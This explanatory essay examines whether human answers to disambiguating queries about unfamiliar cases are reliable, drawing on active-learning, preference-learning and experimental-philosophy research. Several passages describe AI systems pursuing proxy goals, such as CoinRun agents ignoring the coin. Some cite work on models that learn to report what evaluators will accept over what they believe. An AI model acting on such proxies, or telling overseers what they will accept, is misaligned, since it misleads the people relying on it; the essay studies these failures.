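# The reliability of human answers about unfamiliar situations

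## Why machines would ask people about unfamiliar cases

Many AI systems learn what people want from examples, such as labelled photographs, demonstrations of a task or choices between two outputs. The examples are limited and usually fit more than one account of what the person wanted. When those accounts lead to different conclusions about a new situation, the system can guess, act cautiously or ask someone. How useful it is to ask depends on how good people's answers are when the situation is also new to them.

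Suppose engineers train an image classifier on photographs of cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. Sorting by animal and sorting by background both fit every photograph, and more photographs of the same kind won't show which rule the engineers want. A single label from a person for a photograph of a cow in the desert will, because one rule returns "cow" and the other "camel". The example comes from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which turned the idea into a working method. The two rules are *rival interpretations*, which are accounts of what a person wants that fit all the evidence so far but differ on some new case. Asking for the label of the desert cow is a *disambiguating query*, a question put to a person about a case on which rival interpretations differ, in order to choose between them.

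### Goals that the evidence leaves open

The problem also occurs outside textbook examples. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that seemed to work well on chest X-rays until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the program was picking out patients who had already been diagnosed. The paper also describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

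Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this predicament as *goal ambiguity* in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Two goals are ambiguous if the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution of situations that occurs in training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are ambiguous if the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so no amount of training reward can favour one over the other.

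The harm from this ambiguity depends on how often the true goal and its proxy later call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models this with two proportions: α, the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals, and β, the larger share of deployment situations that do. The worrying case has α close to zero and β close to one, because training then provides almost no evidence about which goal is correct, even though the choice matters in nearly every deployment situation.

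Ordinary testing does not reveal the trouble either. Lee, Yao and Finn define the set of near-optimal functions

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

which contains every function whose expected error on the training distribution $p$ is at most some small ε. Any two members give almost the same predictions on data from that distribution, including data that the engineers held back for testing. Standard training nevertheless returns a single member of the set, usually one that relies on the most salient feature. Training several networks separately helps little, since each of them leans towards the same simple rule.

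### Diversify and Disambiguate

The 2022 method begins with a neural network that has one shared body and several output layers, or heads, each of which works as a complete classifier. Engineers train it on two piles of pictures at once. On the labelled pile (cows on grass, camels on sand) every head has to give the right label. On an unlabelled pile from the new setting, which includes some cows in deserts, the heads have to make predictions that are close to statistically independent of one another. The penalty for a pair of heads $i$ and $j$ is the mutual information between their predictions:

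$$\mathcal{L}_{MI}(f_i, f_j) = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

This quantity is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Independence is a better aim than disagreement alone, because two heads that gave opposite answers on every new picture would still rely on the same feature. An optional further penalty keeps a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

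For each unlabelled picture, the program then adds up the distances between the heads' predictions. If the animal head puts the probability of "cow" at 0.95 for a cow in the desert and the background head puts it at 0.05, that picture scores high. A cow on grass, for which both heads return 0.95, scores zero. The program sorts the pictures by score, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that agrees with those labels most often.

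This saves a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues altered standard image collections so that an irrelevant attribute perfectly predicted the training label. In the bird collection, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. After training on these images, their method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On the group of bird pictures where each method did worst, Lee and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. In another test, which joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to identify the better head.

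However, the experiments used the correct labels that came with the datasets, so nobody had to decide how to label an unfamiliar animal. The method treats each label as the truth about what the person wants, and with only four labels, or one, it has almost no way to detect a mistake.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, idealised the human side further by assuming an oracle that always picks the best head, so that they could study how well such methods generate interpretations. Accuracy still fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled pictures departed from the mix that suited the method, and using more than two heads brought no meaningful gain. Even a perfect respondent cannot pick the right rule if it is not among the heads, and an unreliable one can pick the wrong rule when the right one is available.

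Later work moved from animals to preferences, where it is less obvious that a correct label exists. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, start from a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. They give it many heads, which they regard as different valid interpretations of a large population's preferences. One to five labelled examples from a user then shift weight towards the heads that fit that user. The method raised accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. Under a common scoring rule, however, a single mislabelled example can push a head's weight nearly to zero, which is partly why the researchers prefer a bounded rule.

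Robotics researchers have taken up the same idea. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. A human teacher's demonstrations may show clearly how far the arm should stay from the laptop but almost nothing about how far it should stay from the person. Their program starts from a diagnosis of which features the demonstrations neglected, selects pairs of movements using a formula for expected information, and tells the user which feature to compare. In a study with twelve participants, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks, the targeted questions and the explanations each brought the learned goal significantly closer to the true one.

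But the experimenters chose "the true one". They told participants the four objectives beforehand and showed them three movements that served those objectives well. The study therefore measured how accurately people pass on a goal they have been given. This differs from asking people about a goal of their own that they have never had to apply to a case like the one on the screen. One participant's complaint is a hint of this difference, as this person was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the other factors.

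Machines already routinely ask users easier questions that the users know the answers to, such as which of two files they meant. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*, Anthropic's model Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks roughly twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones.

### When the respondent is also at a loss

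Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, invented a case in which the user does not know the answer. In *Beyond the human training distribution* he imagines an AI that runs a company, after training on good and bad business decisions and the changes in share price that followed. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It has planned everything that follows. Shareholders receive prototypes at the annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production and the company closes for good. The shareholders now own the only such bears, which brings them prestige, and the bears turn out to be supportive listeners and excellent managers of their owners' social media accounts.

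Armstrong wrote the story to leave readers unsure whether the AI did what the shareholders wanted. It is neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous, and he invites readers with firmer views to adjust the details until they are unsure too. He wants them to react with "I need to think about this more, and I need more information". A shareholder who received a disambiguating query about the bears would have to answer it while that unsure.

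In the story, two pairs of things that used to go together no longer do. Raising the share price used to be the same as giving shareholders something of value, but no longer is. Armstrong thinks this split is manageable, because one can try to estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare that with the loss in share price. The second split, over the morality of making the bears, is harder. The bears can be compared to pets, to servants or to the use of human tissue, and a person may approve or disapprove of making them depending on which analogy they give the most weight.

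Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, when the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal no longer go together. Franklin, Armstrong and their colleagues use death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went along with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart without killing the patient. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The repair is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This is called *value extrapolation* when people's values depend on the concept.

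Some concepts extend to unfamiliar cases in only one sensible way. A car in a new colour is still a car, and a cow in the desert is still a cow. Other concepts can extend in several ways. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which can be extended to the physicist's quantity or to the felt experience of hot and cold. When the extended meanings conflict, a question that uses the original word may have no single answer.

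He is fairly optimistic about how people handle unfamiliar cases. In *Beyond the human training distribution* he grants that the way people extend their values is contingent and may depend heavily on which analogy comes to mind first or how they heard about the case. But he thinks the results are mostly "non-stupid". People rarely conclude, for instance, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise a share price. In the interview he adds a historical example, the path from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women.

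These are only examples, and Armstrong himself says that extrapolation can fail in practice. They are also weaker evidence that people answer queries reliably than they may seem. Women's suffrage took generations of public argument, whereas a query gets a few minutes of one person's attention. Avoiding disaster is also not enough, because a respondent who can be trusted only to avoid stupid answers may still pick the wrong one when two rival interpretations are both sensible.

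In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong discusses asking people novel questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. When a reader asked whether the answers would reveal a hidden preference or force a choice, Armstrong said they would do a bit of both. He offers no data, but he expects answers to novel questions to contradict one another more than answers to ordinary questions do, depending on phrasing and timing, and still to carry a lot of information.

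### What an answer may lack

"Unreliable" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An answer is *stable* if the person gives it again when asked again. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a person pricing a small violin. The person gives different prices in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and another when told, accurately, that the violin is handmade. A program that asked only once would record one of these prices as the person's valuation.

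*Validity* means that the answer measures what the question was meant to measure. In the example of the robot with the mug, someone comparing two movements may choose the one that keeps the mug upright without noticing how close the arm comes to the person. They might make the same choice every day for a month, but if the question was meant to measure their preference about distance, the program would still infer the wrong thing.

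The remaining property, *determinacy*, concerns the person's values or concepts rather than the reply. They are determinate if they settle the case. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives. He says that for people who have not worked it out, the question is undefined and has several possible answers. Many will give a number if pressed, and they may even stick to it because people like to be consistent, so a stable answer does not prove that they had a preference to report. Rewording the question can correct a misunderstanding, but it cannot uncover a preference that does not exist. Further questions might help the person form one, but that is different from finding out what the person already wanted.

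People's answers may be least reliable on the cases where rival interpretations differ. The interpretations agree on familiar cases because certain features go together there. People learned their concepts from the same kind of cases, in which the heart and the brain stopped together and nobody had grown a companion from brain tissue. A case that separates these features may therefore be unfamiliar to the respondent as well as the machine, and past use of a concept may not settle whether it applies (philosophers call this open texture). If so, ranking cases by disagreement would select questions whose answers deserve the least trust, and the method would act on only a handful of those answers.

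Friedl and colleagues study systems that learn to answer questions from human feedback. "Report what you believe" and "report what the human evaluator would accept" fit the training equally well as long as the evaluator is always right. The two goals call for different answers where the evaluator would be wrong, so in those cases the evaluator's verdict by definition favours the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback in training is perfect.

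A case that is unfamiliar to a machine need not be hard for a person. The two rules disagree completely about a cow in the desert, but any child can label it, because people have seen animals in many places and the classifier has not. Diversify and Disambiguate scores a case only by how far the heads' predictions differ, so a cow in the desert and a teddy bear with human brain tissue could both rank at the top of the list.

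## Choosing questions that people can answer

In 1992 two computer scientists, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum, tried to train a neural network to read handwritten digits by having the learning algorithm generate images for people to identify. The attempt failed because people could not answer the questions reliably. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997) that a typical question showed a shapeless blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and that the replies were very inconsistent. Settles writes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009) that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

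The same approach had worked very well when a computer program supplied the answers. It had problems when people supplied them because of where the algorithm searches for its questions.

### Why the algorithm asked about blurs

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang start the search from two examples with different labels, such as pictures of the digits 5 and 7. The correct label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The algorithm asks for the label of the midpoint, which for two images is their pixel-by-pixel average. If the reply is "5", the change must come between the midpoint and the 7, so the algorithm next asks about the middle of that half. Each reply halves the remaining stretch. Once the algorithm has found one point where the label changes, it looks for others nearby until it has enough to calculate one flat piece of the network's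 boundary.

A program that can compute the right label can answer such questions easily. The method reached 99% accuracy on two artificial problems in an hour and a half. Standard training had stalled on both after 150 hours, getting only 90% of the training data right.

The search is designed, though, to close in on the *decision boundary*, the set of cases where the verdict switches. After ten replies the remaining stretch is about a thousandth of its original length, and a person could easily give either answer for any image in it. Angluin and colleagues point out that this is normal, because psychologists had already found that people are inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

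Halving also cannot recover from a wrong reply, because it permanently discards the half that contains the true crossing point. A wrong reply close to the boundary moves the estimated point only a little. But the algorithm then looks for its other points a short distance from the first, so even a small error may tilt the whole plane. In response, Angluin and colleagues designed algorithms that can handle "I don't know" as a reply.

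Making up questions can work. Settles describes a laboratory robot that invents its own experiments on yeast and checks whether the yeast grows. The robot spent a third as much on materials as it would have by simply running the cheapest experiments. It can get a usable result from any mixture, however odd, whereas a person shown an odd image may be unable to say what it is.

With human respondents, the common alternative is to let the program choose only from real examples, as Diversify and Disambiguate does with its unlabelled photographs. Every question then shows something that exists, though it can still be ambiguous, since people do write digits that could be a 1 or a 7. But a case near the program's boundary may be far from the person's, as with the cow in the desert. In one of Settles's examples, a program learns to separate newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey.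 After 30 labels, it reached 73% accuracy when the posts were picked at random and 81% when it chose the posts for which its predictions were least certain. A human reader would presumably find most of the chosen posts easy.

### What a reply is worth

A program therefore needs to distinguish questions whose answers it cannot predict from questions that the person cannot answer either. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, do this with *information gain*, the expected reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about which interpretation is right after an answer is heard. Let $w$ stand for the interpretation, $Q$ for the question and $q$ for the reply. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty. It is zero for a certainty and one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The gain is

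$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q, Q)\big],$$

the uncertainty about the interpretation before the reply minus the average uncertainty after it. This is also the average logarithm of the ratio $P(w \mid q, Q)/P(w)$. By Bayes' theorem that ratio equals $P(q \mid w, Q)/P(q \mid Q)$, and averaging the logarithm of this second form gives

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big].$$

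The first term is the machine's uncertainty about the reply. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right interpretation were known, because the respondent wavers. The difference between them is how much the machine can expect to learn from the reply about what the person wants.

Suppose there are two equally likely interpretations, A and B, and the person can reply "yes" or "no".

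| Question | Chance of "yes" under A | Chance of "yes" under B | Machine's uncertainty (bits) | Respondent's uncertainty (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Near-tie | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The machine is as unsure as it can be about the reply to either of the first two questions, but a reply to the first gives it a hundred times as much information about the right interpretation as a reply to the second. After one reply to the first question, the machine can be 95% sure of the right interpretation. To become as sure from questions of the second kind, it would need fifteen more replies favoring one interpretation than the other. That takes about 136 questions on average, even if the person's errors are independent of one another.

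The second question is a *near-tie*, meaning that the respondent finds the considerations on each side almost equally strong. A blurred digit that could be a 5 or a 7 is also a near-tie. The cow in the desert is a confident disagreement. In principle, a program can look for confident disagreements and avoid near-ties.

### Volume removal and the 4.9 m/s question

In 2019 a popular way for robots to choose questions was *volume removal*, which selects the question expected to rule out the largest share of the candidate reward functions (formulas for how much the person values each possible movement). When a question has two options, its score depends only on how evenly the replies are predicted to split. Volume removal gives the first two questions in the table the same score.

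Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under volume removal, no question scores higher than one that offers the same movement twice. People can only choose at random between identical options, so their answers split evenly and reveal nothing. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimisation software tended to get stuck on some other question before it reached the supposed best one.

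Their example is a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The user's ideal speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Like Baum and Lang's method, volume removal cuts the range in half, here by asking whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, a difference that nobody can see. If users prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 m/s also divides the range at 5, and most people could make it.

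The researchers tested both methods by asking 15 people about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people about a real robot arm reaching among obstacles. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, the information-gain questions also had significantly fewer pairs of options that participants could not tell apart. At the end of each simulated task, participants compared two movements, one based on what each method had learned, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05 in both tasks).

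The last result is the most useful because participants judged, by their own preferences, whether the robot had learned the right thing. Finding the questions easy to answer would not show that it had. However, the tasks were undemanding. People already know roughly how they like a car to drive, and the researchers also had them rank the relevant features beforehand to encourage consistency.

Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when to stop asking questions. They give each question a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when $I - c$ is negative for every available question. The program does not need to look further ahead, because replies about the same unknown give overlapping information. On average, a question provides no more information after other replies than before them, so if no single question is worth its cost now, no series of questions will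 be either.

Suppose that a question in the table is worth asking only if it would provide more than 0.1 bits of information. The near-tie question never meets this threshold. The confident-disagreement question does, and after one reply a second question like it would still provide 0.17 bits. If the two replies agree, a third would provide only 0.01 bits, so the program stops and assigns a probability of 99.7% to its interpretation.

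### A wrong model of the respondent

The program cannot observe the probabilities in the table. It calculates them from a model of how people choose, usually

$$P(\text{choose 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the values of the two options to the person. A difference of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55, and a difference of 2.9 gives 0.95. In this model people make mistakes for only one reason, which is that the options are close in value. There is no term for never having met such a case before.

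This omission can make strange cases look easy. Robotics researchers usually calculate $R$ as a weighted sum of features, and a strange case often has extreme features. The sums then differ widely, so the model predicts a confident choice. In Armstrong's example of semi-sentient teddy bears, an interpretation based on the share price and one based on what shareholders receive would value the bears very differently. The formula would therefore predict a nearly certain verdict under either interpretation and give the question a top score, even though the shareholders would be unsure.

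The table shows how large the resulting errors can be. Suppose the program uses 95% as the probability that the person's reply will fit the right interpretation, but the true figure is 55% because the case is unfamiliar. When the stopping rule ends the questions, the program assigns 99.7% probability to its chosen interpretation, which is right only about 60% of the time. If a misleading analogy lowers the true figure to 40%, the program still assigns 99.7%, but its choice is right only about 31% of the time. In that situation, further questions do harm because they raise the probability the program assigns to the wrong interpretation.

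Searching for the best question makes such errors more likely. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues had the program pick from 500,000 candidate questions. A program that picks the highest-scoring question from so many will tend to pick one for which its model overestimates how sure people are.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the user, and they show how to estimate how noisy a particular user's choices are. This would help less with someone who answers reliably about plates but doesn't know how to answer about teddy bears than with someone who is careless about everything, because the method uses a single noise level for all questions. They also let simulated users reply "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers. But the program predicts that reply, like the other answers, from the difference in estimated value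 between the options, so it would not predict it when a person finds it impossible to compare two options whose estimated values are very different.

### Keeping invented scenarios comprehensible

A program that chooses its questions from real examples is limited to situations somebody has already recorded, and rival interpretations may agree on all of those. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went back to inventing the questions and tried to keep them comprehensible. They use the trolley problem to show why invented questions are needed. A program may have seen only cases in which one track is empty, or in which the train is already on the track with fewer people. Someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who refuses to redirect harm onto a bystander would agree about all of these. They would disagree if the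 train were heading for several people and one person were on the other track, and the program can construct that case without waiting for it to happen.

Their method, ReQueST, searches for the scenario $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The term $J$ estimates how useful a person's judgment of the scenario would be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, which respectively favor scenarios with the most uncertain predictions, the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, and the least similarity to earlier scenarios. The term $p$ is the probability of the scenario under a model of the environment that the researchers trained on recordings. A large λ keeps the scenario close to those recordings, and λ = 0 removes the penalty for implausible scenarios.

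How much realism the method needed depended on the task. In a car-racing video game, the penalty was not enough, because the search produced incomprehensible clips even at high values of λ. The researchers had to start each clip from a real frame, and the strictest setting, in which every later frame had to follow from the model's predictions, gave the best results. A simple navigation task needed less realism. Training began in the corner of a map opposite a trap, and the program could learn about the trap only by generating hypothetical situations there. It did so with λ at zero, and the finished agent never fell in. Agents trained by methods limited to questions about places the agents had actually reached failed 75% of the time.

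Keeping questions comprehensible therefore limits how unfamiliar their scenarios can be. A penalty on improbable scenarios falls most heavily on those that least resemble the recordings, including many of the cases on which rival interpretations differ. A third experiment shows that covering unfamiliar cases can depend on having the right recordings. The researchers gave a classifier labelled images of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4. ReQueST did well, but the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits, so it could already produce images of the test digits. They could not have done this for a situation that has never occurred, because no recordings of it would exist.

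In all three experiments, the respondents were programs, which can label an impossible scene as easily as a real one. The experiments therefore measure what the program asking the questions loses by keeping them realistic, but they cannot measure how many wrong answers people would give to unrealistic ones. The digits that ReQueST was most uncertain about were ambiguous but coherent. They were an improvement on Lang and Baum's blurs, though a person might still not know how to label them.

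Reddy and colleagues also suggest a way for a user to decide when to stop. If the questions that the program is most uncertain about are still easy for the user, the program has more to learn. If the user finds them ambiguous too, that is a reason to stop. This method relies on the user's own judgment of how difficult a question is, whereas Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule calculates the difficulty from a formula. However, users have to notice that a question is ambiguous, and people who settle on the first analogy that comes to mind may not.

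*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, seen from its own point of view, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn to generate convincing clips. Judging the clips took only 10 hours, so nearly all the human effort went into making the questions intelligible. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, the method reduced unsafe behaviour during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the trained agent ate two of the three apples on average.

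This success gives little evidence about unfamiliar cases. After a first round of random clips, the program generated only clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward and did not search for the most uncertain ones. The researchers also told the contractors to give positive scores for approaching an apple and negative scores for being near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues say they assume only that a person can recognise when a clip shows an unsafe state or is heading towards one. Anybody can recognise a fall from a cliff, but Armstrong's shareholders have no equally obvious way to recognise a bad outcome.

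### Near-ties and directed attention

Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about how to treat hard questions. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study pairs of chatbot replies, where a human says which reply is better. They want to predict the better reply in every pair in a fixed collection. They argue for asking about near-ties, where the two replies are almost equally good, because these pairs are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative.

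This result differs from the table's, where the near-tie was almost worthless, because the two problems are different. The table has two interpretations that are far apart, and one good question separates them. Zhao and Jun start with a continuous range of candidates. Once a program knows roughly what people prefer, the remaining candidates are all similar and give the same prediction for a lopsided pair, so the program can already predict the reply. Under the logistic model, a reply's contribution to measuring the remaining differences is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.05 when one has a probability of 0.95. Information gain would also favour near-ties at that stage, other things being equal.

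Zhao and Jun's aim also makes some questions unavoidable. In one of their examples, answers about one pair give no information about the others, and every pair has a clear margin of 1 except for a single near-tie with a small margin ε. The only way to find out which option people prefer in the near-tie is to ask about it, and the number of questions needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the margin quadruples the number. A standard design that spreads its questions evenly over $d$ pairs needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ questions. Zhao and Jun's program needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$, because it stops asking about each pair once the preferred option is clear. With 50 pairs and a margin of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their program needs 150 questions and the standard design needs 5,000. About 100 of the 150 are repeats of the question about the near-tie.

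Zhao and Jun's program ranks each pair by the width of the uncertainty about its margin minus the estimated size of the margin, so it favors near-ties whose margins are also uncertain. On synthetic data, a simpler strategy that always asked about the pair with the smallest estimated margin did much worse than the other methods, because it neglected everything else the program needed to learn.

Two of their assumptions matter a great deal for unfamiliar cases. The first is that every pair has a better option, so no margin is exactly zero. If people's preferences do not settle a case, ε is zero and 1/ε² is unbounded. The second is that each reply varies independently around a fixed preference, so asking enough times will reveal that preference. This fails if a respondent remembers the last answer or makes the same mistake every time. The experiments did not test the second assumption. They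 used synthetic data and a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic, in which each pair has one stored label, so nobody answered a near-tie a second time.

Angluin and colleagues had taken the opposite view of Lang and Baum's blurs. They reasoned that if a person cannot be sure whether something is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter how the finished program classifies it. That is reasonable for a blur, but it would be harder to accept for the teddy bears, because the company has to decide whether to make them.

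In their work on the robot with the coffee mug, Merker and colleagues instead argue that people answer badly because they cannot attend to every feature of a movement at once. Their model of the respondent gives each feature an attention weight, and a weight of zero means the person ignores that feature. When the program tells the user which features to compare, it interprets the reply as if the user had ignored all the others.

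Participants in the user study found questions easier to answer with such an explanation (p = 0.002) and reported a lower workload (p = 0.002). They also understood the purpose of the questions better. But they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and when they ranked the four versions of the system, they did not significantly prefer the ones with explanations. One participant preferred to balance the features without being told where to look.

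Simulations suggest that this participant had a point. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but results got worse as the questions continued. The program learned a lot about the named feature but nothing about how to weigh it against the other features. In another comparison, the standard method's performance levelled off lower with perfectly accurate explanations than without them. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the questions continue, but they leave open when to do this and whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

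The two papers disagree mainly about where wrong answers come from. Zhao and Jun treat them as random noise that grows as two options get closer in value, so their remedy is to ask again. Merker and colleagues think wrong answers also come from looking at the wrong thing, which someone may do in the same way every time, and their remedy is to tell people what to look at. To do that, the program has to know which features matter and which of them the earlier teaching neglected. In the user study the researchers supplied this information, which is easy to do for a mug of coffee near a person. In the case of the bears, the shareholders have to decide which analogy to use, and telling them to concentrate on one feature could make that decision for them.

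## Whether cases that separate rival interpretations must be hard to judge

Philosophers have asked about strange cases for much longer than engineers have. To choose between two theories of knowledge or of right action, they imagine a situation where the theories imply different answers, judge what is true in it, and count that judgment as evidence against the theory that conflicts with it. This *method of cases* works like a disambiguating query, with theories in place of interpretations. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that the method usually fails, because the features that make a case useful for separating theories also make people bad at judging it. If that holds for every separating case, a program that searches for such cases will always ask people about the things they judge worst.

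### Machery's argument

Machery observes that competing theories often agree about ordinary situations. One theory of well-being holds that a good life consists of pleasure, and another that it consists of getting what one wants. People usually enjoy getting what they want, so the theories rarely disagree about actual lives. Robert Nozick's *experience machine* separates them by imagining a device that gives its user a lifetime of convincing and very pleasant illusions, during which the user achieves nothing real. Dixon (2024) explains in *X-Phi within its proper bounds* that Machery likens such cases to laboratory experiments, which scientists set up because natural events rarely discriminate between their theories. But a scientist can check that a thermometer still works in the conditions of the experiment, whereas the measuring instrument in the method of cases is a person's judgment,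 which developed on ordinary cases.

The formal argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Unreliable judgments are severely deficient as a source of knowledge.
2. Most of the philosophical cases that researchers have tested on people elicit unreliable judgments.
3. If most of the tested cases do so, then most philosophical cases plausibly do so too.
4. When most judgments of some kind are plausibly this deficient, people ought to suspend judgments of that kind, except for any that they know to be an exception.
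5. So philosophers ought to suspend judgment about their cases, except those known to elicit reliable judgments.

Machery calls a way of judging reliable in an environment if it tends to produce a large proportion of true judgments there. A counterfeit banknote detector, for example, may be reliable with crude forgeries but not with expert ones. He can therefore hold that people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance, and right from wrong, in everyday life but not in philosophers' examples. He doesn't think this is because the examples are written down or imaginary, since people judge well about situations they read about in newspapers and novels, and about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

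He attributes the difficulty to three "disturbing characteristics", which *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* (Hawke and Schoonen, 2020) labels unusualness, atypicality and entanglement. An *unusual* case is one that people rarely meet in life or in descriptions, so they have had no practice at judging it. An *atypical* case separates properties that normally go together. People may apply a concept by a rule of thumb that works when all the usual signs are present but gives no guidance when only some of them are. In an *entangled* case, details included only to make the story vivid influence the answer, because they are hard to separate from the features the philosopher wants to ask about.

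Atypicality is the characteristic that matters most for machines, because every query that distinguishes between rival interpretations must separate features that have occurred together in the evidence so far.

Premise 3 also depends on these characteristics. Researchers did not pick the tested cases at random, so their results do not automatically extend to other cases. Machery replies that the tested cases are typical, that philosophers use them as templates for new ones, and that most philosophical cases share the characteristics that made judgments about the tested cases unreliable.

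### What the surveys found

The evidence for premise 2 comes from experimental philosophy, in which researchers ask large numbers of people about philosophers' cases. Machery reviews *demographic effects*, in which groups of people answer the same case differently, and *presentation effects*, in which answers change with the order or wording of the cases.

Answers about the experience machine vary with who is asked and how the question is framed. Dixon reports a study in which South Koreans were over 200% more likely than others to choose the machine, and men were about twice as likely as women. In another study, by Felipe De Brigard, people were generally unwilling to enter the machine but also unwilling to leave it when told to imagine they were already inside. They seem to have preferred staying where they were. Asking only about entering would lead to the conclusion that people value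 real achievement over pleasant illusion, and asking only about leaving would lead to the opposite conclusion.

In a case called Truetemp, a man has accurate beliefs about the temperature because of a device in his head that he doesn't know about. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge.

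Machery concedes that such effects are rarely very large, though he adds that several small ones can combine. By the benchmark he uses, a difference is large if it exceeds 30 percentage points. Hawke and Schoonen examine a smaller difference, from a study Machery ran with colleagues on two *Gettier cases*, named after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In Hospital, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home. He phones University Hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is a different woman with the same name, but Paul's wife is in another hospital after a heart attack, so he is right that she is in hospital. In Clock, someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. In the study, 85% of people judged that Paul only has the impression of knowing, and 63% judged the same of the person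 with the clock.

The 22-point difference does not by itself make the answers unreliable. If everyone in one group says "yes" and 70% of an equally large group does, the groups differ by 30 points, but 85% of all the answers agree. If 52% of one group and 48% of the other say "yes", the groups differ by only 4 points, but the pooled answers are no better than coin tosses. Machery therefore looks at how mixed the pooled answers are. For Hospital and Clock together, 74% agree, which Hawke and Schoonen regard as substantial agreement. A program that took the majority verdict of a crowd would get the same result from both cases, but one that asked a single person would get the minority verdict 15% of the time with Hospital and 37% with Clock.

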